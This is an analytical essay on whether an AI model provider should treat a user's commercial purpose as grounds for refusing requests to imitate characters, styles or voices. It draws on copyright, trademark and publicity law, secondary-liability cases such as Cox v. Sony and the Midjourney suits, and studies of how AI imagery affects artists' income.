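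The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026), defines pastiche as a work that evokes an existing one, differs noticeably from it, and uses some of its protected elements to enter into a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with it. The dialogue may be an open imitation of style, a tribute, or humorous or critical engagement. Hidden imitation and plagiarism do not qualify. The Court left the German courts to decide whether "Nur mir" meets the test.

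The definition does not mention money. The Court also ruled that nobody has to prove what the user intended. It is enough that a person who knows the original would recognise the pastiche. A user's stated purpose, whether commercial or artistic, therefore cannot turn a plain copy into a pastiche or disqualify a real one.

*From Sampling to Generative AI* (Migliore, 2026) applies the judgment to AI outputs and concludes that it could cover many of them. One example is the wave of pictures that ChatGPT users made in 2025 in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company. The style itself is free for anyone to use, and the exception might excuse pictures that also take protected elements. Regurgitated training material would not qualify, because mere copying involves no dialogue with the original work.

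Commercial purpose could still matter under the three-step test, which EU law takes from an international treaty. The test allows an exception only in special cases, and only if it does not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Migliore expects this test to become the main limit on AI outputs, especially those that could replace originals in existing markets. Shirts sold in competition with licensed ones would be a natural case for it. But the picture in cases A and B may not qualify for an exception in the first place. A character running past some balloons evokes the original without any obvious dialogue with it, whether the picture is on the banner or the shirt.

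### Trademarks, voices and likenesses

Cartoon characters are often trademarks as well as copyright works. Trademark law is concerned with trade because it mainly protects buyers from being misled about who made or approved a product. The US statute applies to uses in connection with the sale, distribution or advertising of goods or services. In the EU, a trademark owner can object only to use "in the course of trade".

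In *Arsenal v. Reed* (2002), the Court of Justice considered a case much like the T-shirt seller's. Matthew Reed sold Arsenal football scarves from stalls outside the club's ground, with a sign telling buyers they were unofficial. The Court held that he was using the club's trade marks in the course of trade, because he used them in a commercial activity with a view to economic advantage and not as a private matter. The club could object despite the sign. A parent who hangs a banner at home, by contrast, is acting privately.

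A parody that copyright law would allow can still violate trademark law. In *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered a dog toy shaped like a whiskey bottle and named "Bad Spaniels". US law exempts non-commercial uses from claims that a product tarnishes a famous mark. The Court unanimously held that being a parody was not enough to qualify the toy for that exemption, because the company was using the joke as a brand for its own goods.

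Rights in a person's identity go further. The leading case on imitation is *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.*, which a federal appeals court in California decided in 1988. Ford's advertising agency licensed "Do You Want to Dance", a song Bette Midler had recorded, from the copyright owner for a car commercial. When Midler's agent declined to have her sing it, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as possible. Friends and strangers told Midler they had thought she was the singer.

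Midler had no copyright claim. The agency had paid for the song, and the US Copyright Act allows a new recording that imitates the sound of an old one. The court also held that a voice cannot be copyrighted. But it ruled that advertisers who deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product take something that is not theirs, which is a wrong under California law. A jury later awarded her $400,000 against the agency.

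The purpose of the imitation was central to the ruling. The court said that an informative or cultural use of a person's identity is generally immune, but a use that merely exploits the person is not. The same performance in a stage show about 1970s music would have been much easier to defend. The court limited its ruling on vocal imitation in advertising to deliberate copying of well-known, distinctive voices.

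Newer laws depend less on whether the use is advertising. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers simulated voices and applies to anyone who knowingly makes a person's voice available to the public without permission. It has exceptions for uses such as news, comment and parody, but someone who posts a cloned voice can be liable even if they sell nothing.

The table compares the effect of purpose under these rules.

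| Rule | Effect of a commercial purpose | Is a non-commercial purpose enough? |
|---|---|---|
| US fair use | Counts against the user, less so if the work is transformative | No |
| Canada's user-generated content exception | Rules it out | No, three other conditions apply |
| EU private copying | Rules it out | No, the source must be lawful |
| EU parody and pastiche | No fixed effect, but may matter to the balance of interests | No, the work itself must qualify |
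| EU trademark law | Usually needed for infringement | Usually, if the use is private |
| Imitation of a voice under *Midler* | Part of the wrong | Usually |

### From legal disfavour to refusal

A provider needs more than these rules and a user's stated commercial purpose to justify a policy of refusal. It would have to better support each step of the argument: that the law disfavours commercial use, that this user has stated a commercial purpose, and that the assistant should therefore refuse.

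Commercial purpose counts against a user mostly in the law's exceptions, and a user who takes nothing protected doesn't need an exception. The novelist in case C is free to borrow a living author's style even if her novel sells a million copies. If her chapter contained another author's characters or sentences, that author would have much the same complaint whether the novel was sold or given away.

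Some judges worry about competition from works that don't copy any particular book. Authors sued Meta over the use of their books to train its Llama models, and Clifford Chance reports that Judge Chhabria thought they might have won by showing that the models would flood the market with similar books. They offered no evidence of this and lost. Judge Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, had already rejected the same kind of complaint, reasoning that copyright does not protect authors from competition. But both judges were deciding whether a developer could copy books for training. It would be a large step to hold a novelist who sells a book in another writer's style responsible for the combined effect of everyone else's novels.

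The policy also depends on an unstated assumption that the law permits the same output when nobody profits. If it does not, there is no legal reason to refuse only the seller. A user who asks for the full text of a new novel to read has no commercial purpose, but the copy replaces a sale. The Internet Archive lent its scans for free, and the court ruled against it even though it considered the lending non-commercial. Even the Canadian exception for non-commercial users has three other conditions. A provider that treats private purpose as permission will generate infringing copies for users who honestly describe what they want.

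Even if a user truthfully states a commercial purpose, the assistant does not know whether the rights owner has agreed to the use. A designer at the company that owns a cartoon character has a commercial purpose when asking for a T-shirt design, as does a manufacturer with a merchandise licence, and both are within their rights.

The conclusion doesn't follow directly either, because the assistant decides whether to make a file, while a court judges a particular use of it. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court could rule against the licensing of a picture without ruling against its creation. Similarly, a German court held in 2024 that LAION, a non-profit that had compiled a dataset for AI training, had acted non-commercially even if companies later used the dataset for profit, according to Clifford Chance. The seller, too, might use the picture in a proposal to the character's owner instead of on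 a shirt.

This separation has limits. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the 1984 pictures were legal. Making a derivative work is one of the owner's exclusive rights, so the picture may infringe before anyone prints it. If a user wants a design only to put it on goods for sale, a court may see little reason to consider making and selling separately. If the seller in case B has no licence, the plan would have a weak fair use claim, fall outside the Canadian exception and risk a trademark complaint. These problems give a provider good legal grounds for taking the plan seriously, but they do not settle whether it should refuse the picture or warn the seller. They also do not make the parent's identical picture lawful.

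The argument is much stronger where the commercial use is part of what makes the conduct unlawful. Suppose a company asks for a jingle for a car commercial in the voice of a famous living singer. Under *Midler*, the same audio file could be lawful in a programme about the singer's career but unlawful in the commercial. The company has already disclosed two of the facts the singer would have to prove, that the imitation is for a commercial and that it is deliberate. Only her consent remains unknown, and without it the assistant has a sound reason to refuse.

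The same distinction can arise within a single request. If the firm in case D wanted its parody sung in the original singer's voice, its plan to advertise would only weaken its claim to use the words and tune, but could be what makes imitating the voice unlawful.

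## Whose purpose counts when a paid assistant makes the copy

The parent in case A makes no money from the birthday banner, but the provider may. If the parent pays for a subscription, the provider has drawn a protected character for a paying customer, just as it would for the T-shirt seller. A court that looked only at the provider's purpose might treat both uses as commercial. US judges faced the same problem with photocopiers and reached opposite results in two lines of cases.

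### The copy shop that relied on fair use

In the early 1990s, professors at the University of Michigan took course readings to copy shops, which bound the copies into "coursepacks" and sold them to students. Most shops paid publishers for permission, but James Smith, who owned Michigan Document Services, did not. After studying fair use in a law library, he decided that an earlier ruling against the Kinko's chain was wrong, and he advertised that professors could avoid the delays of seeking permission. Three publishers sued over excerpts of up to 95 pages from six books.

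Smith argued that the copying would have been non-profit and educational if the students had done it themselves, and that he merely did it more cheaply. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument by eight votes to five in *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services, Inc* (1996). The majority agreed that the students' use was non-commercial, but the publishers were objecting to a company that copied their books for sale and saved money by not paying them. A for-profit copier could not "stand in the shoes" of its non-commercial customers. The majority added that people who bought *The Nation* to read President Ford's memoirs made no commercial use of them either, and the magazine still lost its case.

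The court did not decide whether the students could lawfully have made the copies. It also relied partly on the *Sony* presumption against commercial use, which the Supreme Court had rejected two years earlier. But the majority thought the publishers would win without the presumption, because they were collecting almost $500,000 a year in permission fees and would lose most of that if every shop did what Smith's did.

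The dissenting judges thought the majority had misidentified the user. Judge Merritt called the students the real users and saw no reason to stop them from hiring someone to do the copying. Chief Judge Martin asked whether a teaching assistant who copied readings for a class would need permission because the professor paid an hourly wage. This is a good argument against a rule that any payment makes copying commercial, but it helps Smith less, because Smith's competitors charged for their labour and also paid the publishers.

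### The copy shops that relied on a licence

Great Minds, a non-profit publisher, sells its school mathematics course Eureka Math in print and offers the files free under a Creative Commons NonCommercial licence. School districts paid FedEx to print the free files, and Great Minds demanded a royalty because FedEx was copying for profit.

In *Great Minds v. Fedex Office & Print Servs., Inc.* (2018), the Second Circuit ruled for FedEx. The judges reasoned that a school district can act only through other people, so a teacher who copies a worksheet is using the district's rights under the licence, and so is a print shop that the district hires. Great Minds could have written a licence that excluded paid contractors, but it had not.

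The Ninth Circuit's *Great Minds v. Office Depot, Inc.* (2019) reached the same result on facts slightly less favorable to the copy shop. Office Depot had sent sales representatives to schools that used Eureka Math, and had paid royalties until a trial court ruled for FedEx. Great Minds argued that the outcome should depend on whose employee did the copying. The court replied that this rule would let a teacher pay to use a machine in an Office Depot shop but not hand the same pages to the clerk to copy.

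The Second Circuit gave two reasons for not following the Michigan case. FedEx sold a copying service rather than ready-made copies, and it relied on the licence rather than on fair use. The first distinction is weak, since Smith also made copies to order for professors. The second matters more because Great Minds had already given the schools permission to copy, and the only dispute was whether they could hire FedEx to do the copying. Smith's customers had no such permission, so he had to claim fair use himself, and a court deciding fair use examines the purpose of the party that claims it.

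### Which copy shop an assistant resembles

| | Michigan Document Services | FedEx and Office Depot | Assistant drawing a cartoon character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplied the original? | The professor | The school | Nobody: the model can draw the character from a name |
| Did the customer have permission? | No | Yes, for non-commercial use | Usually not |
| What did the customer pay for? | A finished coursepack | Copying to order | Use of a general service |

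An assistant makes copies at a customer's request, as FedEx did. In most other ways it is closer to Smith's shop, because the parent has no licence that the provider could rely on. It arguably contributes more than Smith did, since he copied pages that a professor gave him, while the parent may give the assistant only the character's name.

If the provider, rather than the user, makes the copy, the Michigan ruling suggests that a court would examine the provider's purpose, which is the same for the banner as for the T-shirts. A provider that helps only private users therefore cannot assume that their noncommercial purpose protects it.

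A clothing manufacturer with a merchandise licence could probably hire an assistant to draw the shirt design, just as the schools hired FedEx, unless the licence forbids it. The provider would be safer helping the manufacturer than helping the parent, even though the manufacturer's purpose is plainly commercial.

A user's purpose matters most to the provider when the permission depends on it. Suppose a user uploads an illustration under a licence that allows only non-commercial adaptations. If the user wants a version for a classroom wall, the licence covers the work and, on the reasoning in the *Great Minds* cases, the provider's help with it, but it covers neither if the user wants to sell prints. The Ninth Circuit protected copying only for the customer's own permitted use, so the provider would lose that defence if the user said "I will sell this".

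### Direct and indirect liability

All this assumes that the provider makes the copy, which is itself in dispute. Copyright law distinguishes three ways in which a company can be liable:

- **Direct liability** falls on whoever does the copying, adapting or distributing.
- **Contributory liability** falls on a company that intends its product or service to be used for someone else's infringement.
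- **Vicarious liability** falls on a company that profits directly from someone else's infringement and has the right and ability to supervise it.

A direct infringer is liable even if the infringement was innocent, though a court may then reduce the damages. Wilful infringement can increase them, to a maximum of $150,000 per work. In the Michigan case, the Sixth Circuit took wilfulness to mean knowing that one's conduct infringes, and it set aside the damages against Smith because his mistaken view of fair use was not unreasonable. If a provider is the direct infringer, a seller's remark might therefore affect the damages the provider owes, but not whether it is liable.

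The provider's state of mind is central to contributory liability, which the Supreme Court addressed along with fair use in its 1984 *Sony* decision. The Court held that Sony could not be liable solely because it should have known that some buyers would infringe, since the Betamax was capable of substantial lawful uses.

In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court considered two companies whose file-sharing software also had lawful uses. They had promoted it as a way to get copyrighted works, courted users of earlier infringing services and earned more as use increased. The Court held that a company that actively encourages infringement can be liable even if its product has lawful uses, but said that failing to prevent infringement is not enough by itself.

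Neither decision directly addressed a company that keeps serving a customer it knows is infringing. Some lower courts filled that gap with a broader test. In the Second Circuit, according to Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a company could be liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. Under that test, a provider had some reason to worry about a user who announced a plan to sell pictures of someone else's character.

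### What *Cox* did to the argument from knowledge

The U.S. Supreme Court rejected liability based on knowledge in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music owners sent it 163,148 notices of apparent infringement on its subscribers' connections. Cox issued warnings and suspensions but ended service to only 32 subscribers for infringement, while it cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion.

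All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to infringement, meaning that the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Knowing that a customer will infringe is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, says the opinion appears to reject the "knowledge plus material contribution" test.

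Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the result but objected to the majority's rule. She imagined a customer who tells a shop he needs a new connection because a more scrupulous company cut him off after years of piracy. Under that rule, she wrote, the shop could sell him one without fear of liability.

That customer resembles the T-shirt seller in case B. Both volunteer a fact that might make a careful company hesitate, but after *Cox* that fact alone does not make the company a contributory infringer. A general-purpose assistant has countless lawful uses, so a copyright owner would have to show inducement, which depends on the provider's conduct and not the user's. The seller's remark could still matter because of how the assistant responds to it. If the assistant gave tips for selling unlicensed shirts, the owner could cite them as evidence of inducement.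 A note that the seller may need a licence would help the provider, much as Cox's warnings to its subscribers counted in its favour.

Even under the older test, the remark was weaker evidence than it may seem, since the seller may have a licence. Sotomayor would have asked whether Cox knowingly helped particular people to infringe. She thought it had not, because a notice identified an internet connection and not the person using it. A seller's conversation with an assistant provides more information than such a notice. Under her approach, which only two justices took, a seller who added "and I'm not paying for a licence" could put the provider at real risk of liability.

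*Cox* gives AI companies limited protection. The Court did not review vicarious liability, and a provider can filter its outputs, while Cox could not directly control what subscribers did online. A copyright owner would still have to show that the provider profits directly from the infringement, and the provider gets no share of the money from the shirts. The ruling also covers only liability for what someone else does. Cox carried data for people who copied songs, whereas an assistant produces the picture itself.

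### The studios' cases against image generators

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed in September. The first complaint, *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Midjourney, Inc.*, covers both direct and secondary infringement. Warner leaves open who makes the copy. It argues that if the users are the direct infringers, Midjourney is liable for helping them, according to JD Supra's *Ruh-Roh! Major Studios Charge AI Generator Midjourney With Copyright Violations*.

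Midjourney says that its tool responds to users' prompts and that it cannot actively police tens of millions of people, Bloomberg Government reported. The best precedent for treating users as the copiers is probably *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). A cable company let customers record television programmes on the company's equipment, and the Second Circuit held that the customer, whose action caused the recording, made the copy. A user's prompt also starts the process, but the cable customer chose a particular programme and got a recording of it, while someone who types a character's name leaves nearly every line of the drawing to the model.

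Whose purpose counts depends on who makes the pictures. If users make them, a court would judge fair use by what the parent or the seller is doing, and Midjourney would be liable only for its part in their infringement. If Midjourney makes them, the court would start with Midjourney's own business.

In July 2026, Midjourney asked the court to reject the contributory infringement claim because of *Cox*. OpenAI had already succeeded with the same strategy, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026). Midjourney argued that there was no evidence it had encouraged users to produce copyrighted material (Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026)). The studios replied in August that their complaints repeatedly allege that Midjourney intended to facilitate infringement, and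 that the motion ignored vicarious liability (MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026)).

On 29 September, while the two sides were still exchanging evidence, a magistrate judge approved a procedure for Midjourney to hand over the images and videos used to train versions 4 to 8 of its models (PayAuthors, *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image*, 2026).

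The studios have a stronger inducement argument in their suit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind Hailuo AI. They accuse MiniMax of advertising the program's ability to copy famous characters under the slogan "a Hollywood studio in your pocket". Two months after *Cox*, a judge let the suit proceed and accepted both the direct and the secondary claims as plausible, Bloomberg Government reported. The question of who makes the copy therefore remains open.

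### Liability and moral responsibility

A provider may reasonably refuse a request because it does not want to be sued, but that reason concerns the provider's money and doesn't show that the user is doing anything wrong. If the character's owner promised never to sue the provider but gave the seller no licence, the provider would have no legal worry, and any reason it still had to refuse would be moral.

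Legal liability and the moral case for refusing can differ. After *Cox*, an internet company may lawfully sell a connection to someone who boasts of piracy, though it could also decently refuse. Conversely, a provider might owe damages for the parent's banner even if the only harm was one lost sale of party decorations.

A moral case for refusing the seller requires both that selling the shirts without a licence is wrong and that drawing the picture makes the provider partly responsible. Sotomayor's approach is a better guide to the second point than the majority's, because people ordinarily blame someone who knowingly helps with a particular wrong, even if that person did not encourage it. If selling the shirts without a licence is wrong, the seller's remark may therefore matter more morally than it now does in law.

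If the wrong lies in making money from a character without paying its owner, a provider that charges the parent for the banner shares in that wrong, even if it turns away the seller. The provider could answer, like Martin's teaching assistant, that it is paid for its work and charges no more for a cartoon than for a letter to the tax office. That is a fair answer from a general assistant whose subscribers mostly want other things, but a poor one from a company that uses famous characters to attract subscribers. Such a company would be making money from the characters whether its customers wanted banners or T-shirts.

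## Whether profit makes imitation worse

Suppose a parent and a T-shirt seller want the same picture of a character, and neither has a licence. If the seller is doing something worse, the reason is either the money itself or something that tends to come with it, such as greater harm to the character's owner. People who think selling is worse than private use usually point to lost sales, unpaid labour, exploitation or the customs of fan communities.

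### Lost sales

The simplest argument that profit makes imitation worse is about market substitution, the harm to a creator when buyers choose an imitation over the original or a licensed version. Its premises are that it is wrong to use a creator's own work to take away their customers, and that sold copies do this more than private ones. If ten people buy a seller's shirts with a character on them, some of them would otherwise have bought licensed shirts, while a parent who makes a banner of the same character replaces the sale of one licensed banner at most.

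But not every sale of an imitation replaces an official sale. Someone who pays $10 for a shirt at a market might never have paid $30 for the official one, and a child who likes the shirt may ask to see the film. In the argument's defense, a buyer has at least shown some willingness to spend money on the character, while someone who accepts a free picture has not. But free copies can also displace sales more easily than paid ones, because nobody has to be persuaded to pay for them.

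In at least one market, AI images take sales from other images. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large stock-image platform where businesses, bloggers and journalists get pictures for their publications. In December 2022 the platform began to accept AI images in some subject areas but not others, which allowed a comparison. Goldberg (2026) updates the study's figures in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* and estimates that sales of images made without AI fell by 28%, and the number of active artists making them by 29%. These figures cover AI images in general, most of which may not imitate anyone in particular.

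### Unpaid labour

The free-riding argument is that someone who earns money from other people's work should pay them for it, even if no one loses a sale. The people who created the character did the work that makes the shirt worth buying, and the seller earns money from that work without paying them. The parent also enjoys the character for free, but has no income from it to share.

People often profit from work they did not pay for. A café next to a theatre earns money from plays it did not stage, and few people think it owes the actors a share. US copyright law does not rest on the idea that profiting from someone's work creates a debt to them. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court said that copyright's main purpose is to promote progress, not to reward authors for their labour.

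A supporter could answer that the café sells its own coffee, while the seller's shirts would be hard to sell without the character. The argument is therefore strongest when the borrowed part accounts for most of the price. It is much weaker against the novelist in case C, whose readers are mainly paying for her plot and characters. Even the T-shirt seller could settle the debt by paying a share of the takings, so the argument is a reason for the seller to get a licence, but not for anyone to prevent the picture from being made.

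### Exploitation

Many artists call AI image generation theft. In *AI Art is Theft*, the philosopher Trystan Goetze (2024) defends the accusation that developers steal artists' labour. He doesn't think it is a heist, because nobody loses the original picture. Generators sometimes reproduce particular works, but he considers this too uncommon to be the main complaint.

His argument starts from John Locke's theory of property. People own themselves and therefore their labour, and when they work on materials that are free for everyone to use, they come to own the result. Artists work on shared materials such as language, stories and techniques, so they own their pictures. A developer who trains a model on those pictures without permission is like a baker who makes a cake from grain stolen from a farmer and does not gain a right to the cake by baking it.

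Goetze's main worry is that this would make nearly all art count as theft, since artists learn from each other's pictures without asking. He replies that artists share their work on the understanding that other people will draw inspiration from it, and that no such understanding covered the mass collection of pictures for AI training. He adds that a human imitator works slowly from a few references, while an image generator can quickly take work from large numbers of artists, many of them already badly off, to the benefit of large technology companies.

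If Goetze is right, the developer committed the wrong before either user entered a prompt. The banner and the shirts come from the same model, so his argument applies equally to both. Using it against the seller in particular requires the further premise that the seller takes advantage of an artist too weak to refuse or bargain.

Profit plausibly makes imitation worse when a firm uses AI to imitate an illustrator it would once have hired. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, found that its participants feared others would profit from art by cutting out the artists, although most participants did not make money from their own work. It is less plausible that profit makes imitation worse in case B, where a small online seller copies a character that probably belongs to a film studio, because the seller may wrong the studio but can hardly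 exploit it.

### The customs of fan communities

Fans write stories and draw pictures about other people's characters, and many owners tolerate it. The gift argument is that owners and fans accept this copying because nobody profits from it. A seller benefits from the tolerance that others earned by giving their work away, and may provoke the owner into ending it.

The custom is far from universal. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026), a study of online communities where people commission digital art, cites Karen Hellekson's 2009 article on the gift culture of online fandom and newer research on paid commissions for binding fan fiction into books. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) describes Japan's Comic Market as the largest event for selling self-published original and fan works.

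Some communities accept selling but object to AI. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 artists. One said that most conventions ban AI from their artist alleys, the areas where artists sell their work to visitors. By that standard, an artist could sell hand-drawn shirts but might not be allowed to give away an AI picture.

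A defender can still say that people who join a community should respect its rules, whatever other communities do. This is a good reason for the fan-fiction writer in case E to reconsider her donation page if she posts on a site where members expect stories to be free. It matters little for the T-shirt seller, who may never have belonged to a fan community.

### Ten shirts and a million downloads

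To find out whether money or harm matters more, it helps to change one while keeping the other fixed. Suppose the seller prints ten shirts and sells them to ten people at a market. In a second case, the same person gives those people the shirts for free. In a third, the person prints nothing but uploads the design for free, and a million people download it to print their own.

| | Ten shirts sold | Ten shirts given away | A million free downloads |
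|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed sales lost | Ten at most | Ten at most | Possibly thousands |
| Income from unpaid labour | Yes | No | No |
| Exploitation for profit | Depends on who owns the character | No | No |
| Breach of a no-profit custom | Yes, if there is one | No | No |

Someone who gives away shirts with a copied design earns nothing, but the design's owner still loses sales. Uploading the design for free can have the same effect. If a million people download it and only one in a thousand would otherwise have bought a licensed shirt, the owner loses 1,000 sales. An owner who could stop either that upload or a market stall that displaced fewer sales would stop the upload.

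An act that does more harm isn't necessarily worse. A careless driver can do more damage than a pickpocket, yet picking pockets may show worse character. But the uploader isn't careless in that sense, because anyone who offers a free design to a million people can foresee that some will use it instead of buying a shirt. The seller's income still matters, because it creates a debt to the owner that the uploader doesn't have, but it seems to matter little compared with 1,000 lost sales.

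### The student who gave software away

A real case of this kind arose in the US in April 1994, when a grand jury indicted David LaMacchia, a 21-year-old student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Prosecutors alleged that he ran an electronic bulletin board where people could upload and download commercial software, including Excel and the game SimCity 2000, without paying. They put the copyright owners' losses at more than $1 million but did not allege that he had gained anything. The US Attorney in Boston called it the largest incident of software piracy ever, according to MIT CSAIL's *Material on David LaMacchia case*.

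Prosecutors could not charge LaMacchia with criminal copyright infringement because that crime had required some form of profit motive since 1897. By 1994 the wording was "commercial advantage or private financial gain". Prosecutors charged him with conspiracy to commit wire fraud instead, but Judge Stearns dismissed the case in *U.S. v. LaMacchia* (1994). He ruled that they could not use a general fraud law to get around the limits Congress had set for copyright, and warned that their reading of the fraud law would also criminalize the many people who copied a single program for use at home.

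The judge called LaMacchia's alleged conduct "heedlessly irresponsible" at best. He thought criminal penalties should probably apply to deliberate, repeated copying of software even without a commercial motive, but only Congress could create them.

In 1997, the U.S. Congress passed the No Electronic Theft Act, which made it a crime to deliberately copy or distribute works with a total retail value of more than $1,000 within 180 days, even for no gain. Peters (1997), in *Statement of Marybeth Peters*, supported the bill on behalf of the Copyright Office, explaining that piracy could do serious commercial harm without a profit motive and that the existing law had a significant loophole.

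Congress still gave profit a role in criminal copyright law. Deliberate infringement for gain is a crime whatever the copies are worth, so if the ten shirts were worth less than $1,000, selling them could be a crime but giving them away would not be. A profit motive also raises the maximum sentence for a first offence involving at least ten copies worth more than $2,500, from three years in prison to five.

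A person who makes money from copying has a reason to continue and the means to expand, so a profit motive is some evidence of future harm. Congress could have drawn the distinction for that reason, without thinking profit wrong in itself. LaMacchia's case, as alleged, was an exception because the harm grew large without a profit motive.

### Free pictures on Pixiv

Kim and colleagues offer more recent evidence that free work can affect other creators. They studied Pixiv, a large site for anime and manga-style art, before and after NovelAI's image generator launched in October 2022. The tool was better at single illustrations than at comics, which need characters to look the same from panel to panel. Within weeks, AI made up about 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics, so the researchers used comic artists as a comparison group.

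After the launch, illustrators who were already on the site uploaded about 10% fewer pictures than the comparison predicted. The drop was about 14% for those who regularly linked to sites where they sold work or subscriptions. New bookmarks per illustration, a measure of viewers' attention, fell by roughly 30%, and fell furthest for franchises with the most AI pictures.

Most of the AI pictures came from newcomers, who posted about 15 illustrations a month. Only 1.75% of these newcomers regularly linked to commercial sites, so much of the damage seems to have come from pictures that people posted for free. People who posted no sales links may still have hoped to profit, though. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), an earlier study of Pixiv, found that AI creators were more motivated by money than human creators were.

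Nearly three-quarters of the illustrations in the study's main sample were fan works, so many of the illustrators who lost attention were themselves drawing characters that belonged to someone else. Their loss was real, but they held no copyright in the characters, so a provider could not protect them by protecting the characters' owners.

### The case for commerce

Most professional art is made for money, so treating a commercial purpose as a warning sign puts ordinary artists under suspicion. Three-quarters of the artists in the survey by Jiang and colleagues earned their living mainly from their art. A novelist who hopes to pay her rent from her writing is not obviously less deserving of help than someone with a good salary who writes the same chapter at weekends.

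A rule against sellers would also burden small sellers more than large companies. A large company can hire an illustrator or negotiate a licence, but a person with a market stall often cannot. On the stock-image platform, sellers were mostly individuals or small firms, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. The rule would not apply to a well-off hobbyist who had an AI assistant make many pictures of famous characters to hang at home.

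This concern has limits, because imitation also hurts independent artists. Of those surveyed by Jiang and colleagues, 85% never used AI in their work and 99% disliked it. Refusing commercial requests would do them little direct harm and might protect some of their income. The burden would fall mainly on small sellers who do use AI.

Buyers may also benefit from AI images. Goldberg estimates that after the stock-image platform began accepting them, total sales rose by 82% and average quality rose by 10%. A small charity or local newspaper may now find a suitable picture where before it found none. These gains don't cancel an artist's right to be paid for a copied work, but they are a good reason not to treat every lost sale as a wrong when nobody has copied anything the artist owns.

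### Imitating a living artist's style

Stylistic imitation is the clearest case in which someone can be harmed without having a legal right violated. Illustrators have no copyright in their styles, but clients often hire them for those styles. Goetze reports that artists including Greg Rutkowski, a fantasy illustrator whose name was popular in prompts, say they have seen less interest in hiring them since image generators became able to imitate their work.

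For *Copying style, Extracting value*, Porquet, Wang and Chilton (2025) trained a separate image model on 30 works by each of four professional illustrators in New York, with their consent. The illustrators thought the models reproduced colours and textures but missed what made their own styles work. They were more easily satisfied with imitations of each other's work, which suggests that a client in a hurry may accept an imitation that the imitated illustrator considers poor.

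Even before AI, design studios had employees imitate freelancers' styles for a fraction of the freelancers' fees. Many illustrators earn most of their income from branding and advertising, so clients in those fields can seriously harm them by switching to imitations. A fan who wants a dragon in Rutkowski's style for a phone background would probably never have commissioned one.

Evidence on artists' incomes is mixed. In a survey that Jiang and colleagues ran from October 2025 to January 2026, 54% of artists said AI had reduced their income and 90% said it had reduced their opportunities to earn. The researchers recruited largely through their own networks and advertised the survey as a study of AI's effects on work, which may have attracted people with complaints. In a survey by the Freelance League of Japan, about 12% of creative professionals said AI had cut their income over the past year,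 and 2.7% said they had lost more than half of it (The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*).

By contrast, Makridis (2026), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, found little sign that US artists in occupations more exposed to language models had lost earnings through 2023. But exposure to language models is not a measure of exposure to image generators, and the earnings results end before today's image generators came out. None of this research isolates the effect of imitating a particular living artist, so the size of that effect is still unknown.

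Even a proven loss would not settle the moral question, because a new illustrator who works faster and charges less may also take Rutkowski's clients through ordinary competition. On Goetze's view, AI is different because developers built it from the artist's own pictures without permission. That is a serious complaint against the developer, and it gives a provider some reason to be careful when a user asks for a named living artist's style, especially if the picture would replace a commission. It gives much less reason to refuse the novelist, since authors do not usually write chapters of other people's novels for hire, and a reader who enjoys her book can still buy the other author's.

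### When commercial purpose predicts harm

Commercial purpose is therefore mainly a proxy for harm, because it often accompanies harm and is easier to identify. It works better as a proxy when a sale would replace something the creator sells.

| Request | Who may lose income | How well a commercial purpose predicts the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Known character on goods for sale | The owner and licensed sellers | Well, if licensed goods of the same kind exist |
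| Advertising picture in a living illustrator's style | The illustrator | Fairly well, if the client would otherwise have hired the illustrator |
| Novel in a living author's style | Possibly the author | Poorly |
| Advertisement that parodies a song | The songwriter, through lost licence fees | Moderately: few people will play it instead of the song |
| Full text of a new novel | The author and publisher | Poorly: a free copy replaces a sale just as well |
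| Fan fiction with a donation page | Usually nobody | Poorly |

Asking whether the user will profit is a reasonable substitute for asking about harm when the user is making merchandise, but a poor one when the user is copying a work verbatim. For stylistic imitation, it is more useful to ask whether the user would otherwise have hired the artist. A magazine's art director and a self-published novelist both have commercial purposes, but only the art director would probably have hired the artist.

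## What people think is fair

Researchers have asked people which uses of a work are commercial, when the law should allow copying, and what they think of companies that make a profit. A provider could use the answers to design a rule that most users would accept. But many of these studies vary several things at once, so it takes care to work out how much of people's disapproval is about money.

### What people call commercial

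For Creative Commons' *Defining “Noncommercial”* (2009), a market research firm surveyed 1,000 people in the United States who made creative works and 1,005 who used online content, to find out whether the public understood the organisation's NonCommercial licences. When asked to explain the difference between commercial and non-commercial use in their own words, about three-quarters of those who answered said that a commercial use is one that makes money.

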